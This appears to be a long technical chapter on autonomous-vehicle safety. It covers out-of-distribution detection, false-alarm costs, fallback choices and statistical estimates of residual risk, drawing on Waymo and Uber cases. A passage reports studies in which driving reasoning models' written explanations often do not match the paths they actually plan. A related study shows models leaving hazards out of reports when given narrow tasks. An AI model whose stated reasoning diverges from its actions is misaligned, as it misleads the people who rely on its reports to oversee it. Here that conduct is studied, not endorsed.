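The objection is therefore correct that finding no failures in one simulator does not show that none exist, and estimating how many remain is a separate problem. But it is much weaker as a reason not to search, because even simple simulations can expose failures. A simulator with one other car in it could have revealed the collision with the stopped vehicle, and the crosswalk model that ignored people on the kerb failed in a simulation simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

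When time on a test track is limited, engineers learn most from scenarios where two simulators disagree or where the car barely passed in simulation. Small simulator errors can change the result in these scenarios, whereas a car that stops 30 m short of a pedestrian in simulation will probably stop in reality too, provided it detects the pedestrian.

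## Detecting unanticipated situations while the system runs

Even together, the analysis and the search will miss some situations. An automated vehicle must therefore detect, while driving, when it encounters something its designers did not prepare it for, and respond safely even if it cannot identify it.

### Why a classifier gives a familiar answer

A standard classifier has a fixed list of classes. It calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *fₖ*(*x*) is the logit of class *k* for image *x*, then

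*p*(*k* | *x*) = exp(*fₖ*(*x*)) / Σ exp(*fᵢ*(*x*)), where the sum covers every class *i* on the list.

The probabilities always add up to 1. If the list contains only vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, the formula has to divide the whole probability of a horse and cart among those three. The result can also look very certain, as these invented numbers show:

| Input | Logits (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle) | Probability of "vehicle" | Energy |
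|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 10, 7, 7 | 91% | −10.1 |
| Horse and cart | 2, −1, −1 | 91% | −2.1 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both rows. The evidence for every class was much weaker for the horse and cart, but the formula discards that information.

Adding a class called "other" helps only partly, because engineers have to train it on examples, and the next strange object may look more like a car than like any of those examples. The system also needs a safe response to objects classed as "other", which Uber's system lacked.

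The last column of the table is a score that keeps the lost information:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σ exp(*fᵢ*(*x*))

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes using energy, a score computed from a classifier's outputs, to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning data unlike the model's training data. Strong evidence for any class makes the energy low, so a monitor can flag every input whose energy is above a threshold. In one example, softmax gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and an unfamiliar one 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images across six test collections, and energy accepted 33%. Further training with a large set of unrelated pictures reduced this to about 3%, but a developer who relies on that training is assuming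 that unanticipated situations will resemble those pictures.

Another kind of score ignores the classes and measures distance from the training data. Schmidt and colleagues reduce each image to a list of average feature values, *z*, and calculate

*s*(*x*) = −‖*z* − *z*₍₅₀₎‖²

where *z*₍₅₀₎ belongs to the 50th most similar training image. A very negative score means that even the closest training images are far away.

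### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions

A cow on a clear road is an unfamiliar object in familiar conditions, and a car in thick fog is the reverse. One detector seldom handles both well. The cow fills a small part of the image, so a score of how unusual the whole image is can miss it. Fog changes the whole image without making any one object stand out.

Schmidt and colleagues therefore use separate detectors. They also tried a shortcut, averaging a model's uncertainty about each pixel over the whole image, but it did worse than guessing in seven of ten tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The distance score reached about 99% or more on four of the five collections of changed conditions, but only 85% on fog.

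Light fog was the hardest to detect. With a related score, AUROC was 68% in the lightest fog and 98.5% in the densest. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this matters little, because light fog hardly affects how well the models recognise a street scene. However, in their test with small obstacles on the road, the same light fog raised one model's false-positive rate from 26% to 45%, while the other model was unaffected. Whether fog too thin to detect is harmless therefore depends on the model and the task.

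Unclear inputs and unfamiliar inputs need different responses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that a vehicle may have to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. Slowing down gives the camera more time to read the blurred sign, but it doesn't help the vehicle work out what the new sign means.

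They also criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A van with a sofa on its roof is unfamiliar but usually harmless, while a child running out between parked cars is a familiar danger. A system that braked only for unfamiliar situations would brake for the van and not for the child, even if its detector classified both correctly.

Some monitors compare where the software predicted a road user would be a moment later with where that road user actually was. A run of large errors suggests that the software's assumptions don't fit the situation. Such a monitor could have raised an alarm before the Tempe crash, provided it kept its record of errors each time the software reclassified Herzberg.

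### What a false alarm costs

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. At the setting Liu and colleagues used, which rejects 5% of familiar images, it would raise 1,800.

Suppose a vehicle meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 1,000 hours, and the better detector catches 95% of these. The detector will also raise about 36,000 false alarms in that time, so only about 1 alarm in 38,000 will be real. Braking hard for every alarm would make the vehicle more dangerous. Sending every alarm to a remote operator would also fail, since a fleet of 100 vehicles would generate one every second.

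Engineers in this position are under strong pressure to suppress alarms. They can raise the detector's threshold, which misses more real hazards, or ignore alarms at places that often cause them, which leaves the vehicle unprotected there. They can also make the vehicle wait to see whether the alarm persists, as Uber did when it suppressed braking for one second.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row before the software acts prevents fewer false alarms when errors persist from frame to frame. If errors in successive frames were independent, the rule would cut false alarms to one in about 28,000 hours. But a shadow that causes a false flag in one frame is usually still there in the next. If a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 false frames an hour come in 3.6 episodes, and 81% of these last at least three frames, which leaves about three false alarms an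 hour. Waiting also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 45 mph travels 4 m, and the software never responds to a real hazard that the detector flags only in alternate frames.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures a detector by its mean time to a false alarm and its worst-case average delay in detecting a real change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses similar measures and reports that stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection.

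A better way to reduce the pressure is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a response would prevent and *C* the harm that a needless response would cause. Responding is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 1,000 times *C* for a hard stop, the vehicle should stop hard only if *p* is above 0.1%. The alarm in the example has a *p* of 0.0026%, which is far too low. Easing off the accelerator needlessly might cause a hundredth as much harm as a needless hard stop. If easing off prevented the same harm as a hard stop, it would be worthwhile above 0.001%, so the alarm would justify it.

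In practice a gentle response prevents less harm, and nobody knows the values in the calculation precisely. The calculation still shows why a single threshold for every response works badly. The vehicle should record the alarms that any filter removes, because otherwise nobody can find out whether any were real.

### Detecting occupied space

A vehicle can avoid an object without identifying it if its software detects that something solid is in the way. This detection does not require a list of object classes. *LOC* (2025), a paper on mapping the space around a vehicle, argues that detecting unknown objects matters more in driving than classifying them in detail.

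*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that simply switching an existing detector to a single class, "object", is ineffective for detecting unfamiliar objects. A likely reason is that the detector was trained to treat everything without a label as background.

*TriO* (Sykora, Biswas et al., 2026) describes a system from the self-driving company Waabi that learns from geometry. A lidar beam passes through empty space until it hits something, so the software marks the space along the beam as free and a short stretch behind the hit as occupied. It then estimates the ground surface and counts whatever stands above it as an obstacle. Depth estimates from the camera add low objects that lidar can miss. The aim is to separate surfaces the vehicle can drive over from anything that blocks its path.

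They tested it on a dataset of real drives past unusual objects, from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). The geometric labelling method found 79.9% of the lidar points on such objects. Methods that search an image for things described in words found at most 59.5%, even when given the object's name.

The geometric labels have a smaller lead in the finished system. The model trained on them found 71.3% of the points, against 68.8% for the same model trained on labels from the best word-based method. Its lead was larger in average precision, which also penalises false detections (81.6% against 72.3%). The model missed about three points in ten, but it may have missed a smaller share of objects, since a few points may be enough to reveal one.

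For comparison, *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks which parts of a 3D map contain unfamiliar objects, with an AUROC of 65.5%. The tests are too different to rank the systems, but detecting whether something is there is probably easier than detecting whether it is unlike anything in the training data, and whether something is there is closer to what the planner needs to know.

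Class-free detection finds occupied space without identifying what fills it, so it may not distinguish a plastic bag from a concrete block of the same size, and it can miss a hole in the road. Occupancy at one moment also does not show where an object is going. Sykora and colleagues train their model to estimate movement from radar, but radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, so it picks up little of the movement of a person crossing straight ahead.

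### Braking that does not depend on the main system

An independent emergency brake is the simplest use of data about which space is occupied. A separate computer, preferably with its own sensors, checks whether anything solid is in the vehicle's path and brakes if a collision is close. It doesn't need to classify the object, infer its goal or predict its movement far ahead.

Even a late response is useful. A car travelling at 45 mph that starts braking at 7 m/s² when it is 20 m from an obstacle will hit it at about 25 mph, with about 70% less kinetic energy than if it had not braked.

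The benefit of a separate emergency brake depends on it failing for different reasons than the main driving system. If the main system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the brake misses one in 10, together they miss one in 10,000, provided the failures are unrelated. If low sun blinds the cameras of both, the combination may be little better than the main system alone. The same is true if they share a power supply, or if a setting turns the brake off whenever the main system is driving.

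An automatic emergency brake can cause a crash by stopping for steam or a metal sign above the road when a lorry is close behind. Designers usually deal with this by making the brake act late, so it works best as a last resort, backing up a planner that slows the vehicle earlier.

### Choosing a fallback

Hodge and colleagues' review of detection methods describes two broad responses to an alarm: asking a person to intervene, or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance. For a road vehicle, these become four main choices, each dangerous in some circumstances.

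| Fallback | When it suits | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Visibility is poor, or something uncertain is far ahead | Traffic behind is much faster, or the vehicle keeps moving towards something it cannot detect |
| Stop in the lane | The path is blocked, or the vehicle can no longer see well enough to continue | The vehicle is on a motorway, in a tunnel, on railway tracks or in the way of an ambulance |
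| Leave the road | There is a clear space, and the vehicle can check the route to it | A cyclist is alongside, or a person is under the vehicle |
| Ask remote assistance | The vehicle has stopped safely, and the answer is visible on its cameras | Seconds matter, the connection fails, many vehicles ask at once or the person is wrong |

Slowing down requires little information about the surroundings, but leaving the road requires an accurate picture of the space beside the vehicle, the surface at the edge and anyone in between. A vehicle that has just detected a fault in its own perception should therefore avoid leaving the road if it can. After a collision, a vehicle should stay still by default until someone has established where the people are. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a crash and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it.

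Remote assistance is too slow for an emergency. If a person takes ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers 134 m in that time. The person also sees only what the cameras send and can make mistakes, as happened with a Waymo vehicle in Austin. The system is safer if the person's answer only permits a manoeuvre and the vehicle's own checks can still block it.

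The best fallback can also change over time. Stopping in a city lane may be the best choice for ten seconds but a poor one for ten minutes, so a fallback needs a second step.

### Models that omit what nobody asked about

Developers have begun to use language and vision-language models, which interpret text or images and answer in words, to describe road scenes and check for hazards. A narrow instruction to such a model is itself a specification, so it can also have gaps.

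In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow task makes models leave out dangers they would otherwise report. The idea comes from an experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

The main test used 100 written scenarios. Of these, 64 described a chest scan with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The other 36 described a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. Four models received each scenario with three instructions: to report everything important, to report on the nodule or the lead vehicle, and to report on that and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard.

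| Share of answers that mentioned the hazard | Report everything | Report on the target | Report only the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | About 100% | 8% to 53% | 0% |
| Driving | About 100% | 58% to 97% | 8% to 33% |

The middle column matters most because nobody told those models to leave anything out, whereas a model ordered to mention nothing else is following instructions. In a related test with images, GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image while counting ribs, but it mentioned the star 96% of the time when asked to describe everything.

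Larger models did not reliably do better. On a smaller set of chest-scan scenarios, none of GPT-5's valid answers to the two narrow instructions mentioned the hazard, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for the milder instruction. At most 9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mentioned it, compared with 83% to 96% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

Shin also tested having a second model compare the first model's report with the original description and look for omissions. This check recovered the missing finding in all 24 scenarios, but it also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios that contained no hidden danger. At that rate, a vehicle that ran the check once a second would get 450 false alerts an hour, so the check suits a written medical report much better than a moving car.

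The study has one author, who used AI models as judges and spot-checked their judgments. The scenarios came from templates, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The test involved no vehicle, and the driving hazards were already written into the text, so it shows what the models left out of a report, not whether a camera system would have detected the child. The finding still supports the easy precaution of asking any model that monitors a road scene an open question as well as the narrow one, and comparing the answers during testing.

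### Does learned driving remove the specification problem?

Uber's engineers had to list the goals a pedestrian could have, and they left out crossing the road between junctions. An end-to-end model has no such list, and it may learn to brake for pedestrians between junctions if it is trained on enough recordings of drivers doing so. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that vision-language models also have broad knowledge from the internet, which can help them interpret situations that no driving dataset contains.

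In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual driving scenarios, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather, and used them to compare ordinary end-to-end models with models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. Neither kind had trained on the scenarios. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, planned paths that were on average 2.5 m from the reference path, against 10.0 m for the best ordinary model.

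The advantage did not extend to AutoVLA, another reasoning model, whose average error of 22.1 m was larger than that of all three models without reasoning. Removing the written reasoning sometimes improved the driving and sometimes made it worse. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better training data or design rather than from reasoning.

The models also often failed to do what they had written. In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one of the stated steering or speed actions did not match the planned path. Alpamayo 2, the best planner, matched fully in only 14% of scenarios. When the written plan and the path disagreed, the written plan was usually better, and carrying it out typically improved the driving. This supports the optimists, since the models contain useful knowledge that their driving does not yet use. It also means engineers can't treat the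 written reasoning as a record of why the vehicle acted.

Two other recent papers support the second point. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from images and found that models could revise their explanation without changing their driving to match. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models and found that they made confident driving decisions even with no image.

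The strongest evidence that the gaps remain comes from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tested seven learned models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' average success rate was 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. The rate for SimLingo, which is based on a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%.

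The worst failures came when the training data rarely showed the right response. Models drove into roads completely blocked by lorries or hay bales. PlanT 2.0 did so even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of the four best models fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of them had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

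A rule-based driver declined only slightly, from 97% to 95%. It did well because the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenarios, and it also received perfect information from the simulator, so the comparison favors rules. The learned models had trained on a narrow range of simulated driving, and a company with millions of hours of road recordings should do better. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real vehicles.

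On this evidence, learned driving moves most of the specification into the training data and the objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Omissions can be hard to see in an objective that averages over many cases. Suppose a model learns by minimising its average distance from the paths human drivers took, and it is wrong by 10 m in one clip out of 100,000. That adds only a tenth of a millimetre to the average error. Even if the clip shows a person stepping into the road, a developer who looks only at the average will miss the error. Human drivers also rarely demonstrate some of the behaviour a driverless vehicle needs, such as waiting at a blocked road for remote help.

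A learned driver still has advantages, because a large dataset contains many situations that no analyst would have listed, and the model may respond sensibly to some that the dataset lacks. But developers can't see the gaps directly, so they should keep a short list of written requirements outside the model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes one such design, in which a monitor watches an unchanged learned driver and proposes a recovery when it gets into trouble, while a rule-based verifier decides which proposals may reach the controls. A rule to brake for any occupied space ahead would have stopped the car with lidar before the painted wall, as long as the rule used the lidar data directly rather than the learned driver's interpretation of it.

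## Estimating how many failures remain undiscovered

Analysis, simulation and monitoring find some failures, but before a vehicle goes into service, its developer also has to judge the residual risk, which includes failures that nobody has found yet. Statistics can help the developer use the record so far to estimate an upper limit on how common those failures are.

### What a record without deaths shows

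Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a particular event, such as a death. If the event has the same small probability *p* in every mile, the chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The chance of a record with no failures is 5% when *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate *p* were higher than 3/*n*, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the rate, though the true rate may be far lower.

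NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives the US death rate for 2025 as 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. (The projection for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99, but first-quarter rates tend to be lower than full-year rates.) A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles (3 divided by the 2025 rate) without a death to show that it is no worse than the national average, and each death would increase the distance required.

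| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

Short records are weak evidence about rare events. Uber's fleet had driven its Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious crash rate would have been about one in 17,000 trips.

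### RAND's argument and what has changed

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Using the traffic death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

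To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for a hundred vehicles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety". They were more optimistic about injuries, which are much more common, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers in that respect.

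*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for using a normal (bell-curve) approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters for a fleet with one or two deaths, so the table above uses exact limits. It matters little for RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles, because the approximation works well with 96 deaths.

When RAND published its report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which succeeded Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million in March, so the fleet was adding up to 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months and the 8.8 billion in a little over 40 years.

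Waymo's total is almost exactly the 272 million miles in the first row of the table, but this does not complete the test, because that row applies only to a fleet with no deaths and the calculation assumes one unchanging system. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

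RAND also argued that test driving alone could not prove safety before release, and that argument still holds. Waymo gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers on public streets, so the public bore the risk in the meantime.

### How likely the next surprise is to be new

The 3/*n* limit is no use for events that keep happening. A test fleet has frequent surprises, meaning unsafe events its engineers did not expect, and they need to know how often the next one will be of a type they have never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a record contains *N* surprises and *f*₁ of them belong to types seen only once, then

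chance that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ *f*₁/*N*

If a hypothetical fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises, and 400 of them were the only one of their type, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. This is because each of those 400 would have been of a new type if it had come last, since none of the other 999 surprises matched it. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that the estimate is biased, but with 1,000 surprises the bias is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

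If the fleet recorded those surprises over 10 million miles, it is still encountering a new type about every 25,000 miles. We can't tell from this estimate how many types are left, because the missing 40% could consist of about five hundred rare types or fifty thousand extremely rare ones.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied the idea to movement data from wearable sensors. One dataset had 14 states when they classified it by activity alone, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity. The share of the data in thinly covered states also rose. Likewise, an engineer who files every event under "pedestrian in road" will get a reassuringly low estimate, which will become alarming if they also record clothing, lighting and weather. A sensible convention is to give two surprises the same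 type if one correction would fix both. The estimate is then the chance that the next surprise will need new engineering work.

Pal and colleagues extend the measure by counting states seen fewer than a chosen number of times, since one example is seldom enough to train or test on, and by weighting each state according to the harm it could cause. However, their published figures use each state's observed frequency as its probability. This assigns zero probability to states nobody has seen, so the figures understate the problem.

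Software testers use the same estimate. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and the tester as an ecologist. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it reveals a new species, because any error would be a new species. The estimate works only if testers keep drawing inputs in the same way. A search that steers towards failures does not sample traffic as it occurs on the road, so its count of failures seen only once can't be used to estimate the risk on the road.

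*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats the question of how much data a developer needs to have probably seen every category above a chosen frequency as a problem of collecting a full set of coupons. A developer needs about 30,000 recordings to be 95% sure of seeing a particular category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and about 99,000 to be equally sure of seeing all of 1,000 such categories.

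### Heavy tails

How much safer a vehicle becomes when failures are found and fixed one at a time depends on how the risk is spread across failure types. Koopman has argued since 2018 that much of the risk may lie in a "heavy tail" of failure types that are each extremely rare but so numerous that together they pose a serious risk.

One imaginary vehicle has 100 failure types, each occurring once per million miles. Another has 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. Both fail once every 10,000 miles on average, so after 10 million miles of testing each has failed about 1,000 times.

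| | 100 types, one per million miles each | 100,000 types, one per billion miles each |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by fixing ten types | 10% | 0.01% |
| Types found in 10 million miles | Practically all 100 | About 995 |
| Types seen only once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next failure is new | Near 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between failures after fixing every type found | Hundreds of millions | About 10,100 |

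The second team has corrected almost ten times as many problems as the first, but its vehicle is only 1% safer. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same point with rarer failures. After a billion miles of testing and repair, the vehicle with a heavy-tailed distribution of failures still has one unsafe surprise per 1.01 million miles, compared with one per million at the start.

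Koopman's slide on the real world labels it a heavy-tail distribution with a question mark. The question mark is justified, because the argument assumes a heavy tail without establishing that one exists. A developer can test this assumption by counting the failure types that appear only once in its own records. The two vehicles have the same number of failures but very different numbers of these one-off types. The invented fleet with a figure of 40% would fall somewhere between them.

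The calculation also assumes that each correction removes one type, which is often too pessimistic. When Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history, the change could help with any object whose label kept changing, including objects nobody had listed. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) therefore limits its conclusion to a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process. It recommends generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations, and building vehicles that can detect a surprise and stay safe. In a recent essay, Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing and fleets encounter more of it as they expand.

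### Why old evidence loses value

A failure rate applies only to the software version and mix of situations in which it was measured. If either changes, the miles driven before the change don't measure the current failure rate.

Suppose a vehicle mishandles one in 1,000 encounters with trams. In its first city it meets a tram every 100,000 miles, so it fails on average once per 100 million miles and will probably drive 50 million miles without a failure. In a second city, where it meets a tram every 1,000 miles, the same software fails on average once per million miles.

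Human crash rates are a poor guide to which city will be harder for an autonomous vehicle. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate is slightly higher in Los Angeles (0.86, against 0.67 in San Francisco). This difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the large drop in Los Angeles that we would expect from the human rates.

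A software release can have a similar effect, especially when developers retrain a learned model, because a change meant for one situation can alter behaviour in others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test evidence to come from the same version as the claim it supports, with some road testing for each version. Applied strictly, this rule would reset *n* to zero with every release, so a company that updates its software every few weeks could never accumulate much evidence.

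Bayesian methods offer a compromise by combining new miles with confidence from other sources. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a deliberately pessimistic version. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs compatible with that statement. After *n* miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required limit *p* is approximately

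*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*) e^(−(*p* − *ε*)*n*))

Let *p* be the current US death rate and the target *ε* be a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 80% confident of meeting the target needs about 157 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the system's death rate is below the national rate. The requirement is about 75 million miles with 90% initial confidence and about 297 million with 50%. Because the required mileage depends so heavily on the initial confidence, that confidence needs its own evidence. If it comes from simulations without pedestrians, the formula will reduce the required road testing even though those simulations didn't test how the system handles pedestrians.

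*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to a change of conditions. In its example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the vehicle. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. This is an easy case, since the software stays the same and the conditions improve. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city would struggle to justify 90% confidence that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

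### When to stop testing

ISO 21448 requires developers to show with "sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unidentified dangerous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating that risk but finds no numerical limits. Developers have to choose the limits themselves, and should do so before they see the results.

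A developer can pass almost any test by repeating it enough times. Suppose a vehicle passes if it drives three times the minimum permitted average distance between failures without failing. A vehicle whose true average is exactly that minimum has a 5% chance of passing. If the team makes a minor change after each failure and restarts the count, the vehicle has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts, even if none of the changes has any effect.

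A defensible rule could look like this, with invented numbers:

- On the release intended for service, in the intended area, the 95% upper limit on injury crashes is below one per million miles. That takes 3 million miles with no such crash, or 4.7 million with one.
- For each situation on a published list, such as a stopped school bus or a person using a wheelchair, the vehicle completes 3,000 varied encounters without unsafe behaviour. This puts the upper limit at one failure per 1,000 encounters.
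- Of the last 1,000 surprises, fewer than 50 were the only one of their type, and none of those could have caused a serious injury.
- A failure continues to count after a correction until separate tests show that the correction works.
- Testing starts again after a major release, a move to a new area or the discovery of a new kind of dangerous failure.

The second condition addresses a weakness in the first. A vehicle can drive 3 million miles and encounter very few people in wheelchairs, so a low overall rate would provide almost no evidence about failures involving them.

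No rule of this kind can establish a death rate before launch, and a heavy tail makes the task harder. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards for high confidence may be too expensive, even when all the available evidence is favourable. The practical answer is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer uses the record so far to work out how much failure-free driving it can safely predict, then uses that prediction to set the next stage.

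The 3/*n* limit gives a rough illustration. After 3 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on the serious crash rate is one per million miles, so another 100,000 miles carries at most about a 10% chance of one. If that stage passes without a serious crash, the next can be slightly longer. Stages based on this limit alone grow by only about 3% each time, so developers who want to expand faster need strong evidence from other sources.

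### Overall crash records and particular failures

Waymo's record on public streets is the largest available for a driverless fleet, and it compares very favourably with that of human drivers. These figures run to the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
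| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since with 7 crashes observed, the 95% range for the expected number reaches only about 14, which is 85% below the benchmark. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions that caused injuries, with 88 crashes compared with 169 expected.

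The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US regulators require, and they count crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its vehicles drive, and raises the injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The comparison excludes freeways and cannot adjust for time of day. It also pools all software releases, so it does not measure how safe the current release is.

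Outside checks exist but are limited. Journals have peer-reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. Waymo cites no check that used data collected independently of the company.

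Critics question both the comparison with human drivers and the use of an average as the test. The human average includes drunk drivers, and Koopman (2024) notes that alcohol or other impairment is involved in 28% of US road deaths. Koopman's larger objection is that being safer on average is only the first of several requirements. Others include avoiding negligent driving, fixing specific known dangers, and not moving risk from one group to another. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that risk can shift this way even while total harm falls.

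Waymo's data address that last concern well for pedestrians as a whole, but they can't do so for smaller groups, such as children getting off a school bus. In September 2025 a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records no crash or injury. But the system had already driven more than 100 million miles, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced a recall that December, its statement also cited twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have.

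Both statements were accurate, and they don't conflict. Waymo's vehicles were in roughly 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 1,020. If the school-bus flaw had caused five more such crashes, each injuring a child, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen by only half a percentage point.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who compares the averages argument to a drug company excusing deaths in a cancer trial because people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. Waymo says it decides separately, before each release, whether its vehicles are safe enough, and it does not claim that the crash comparison shows they are.

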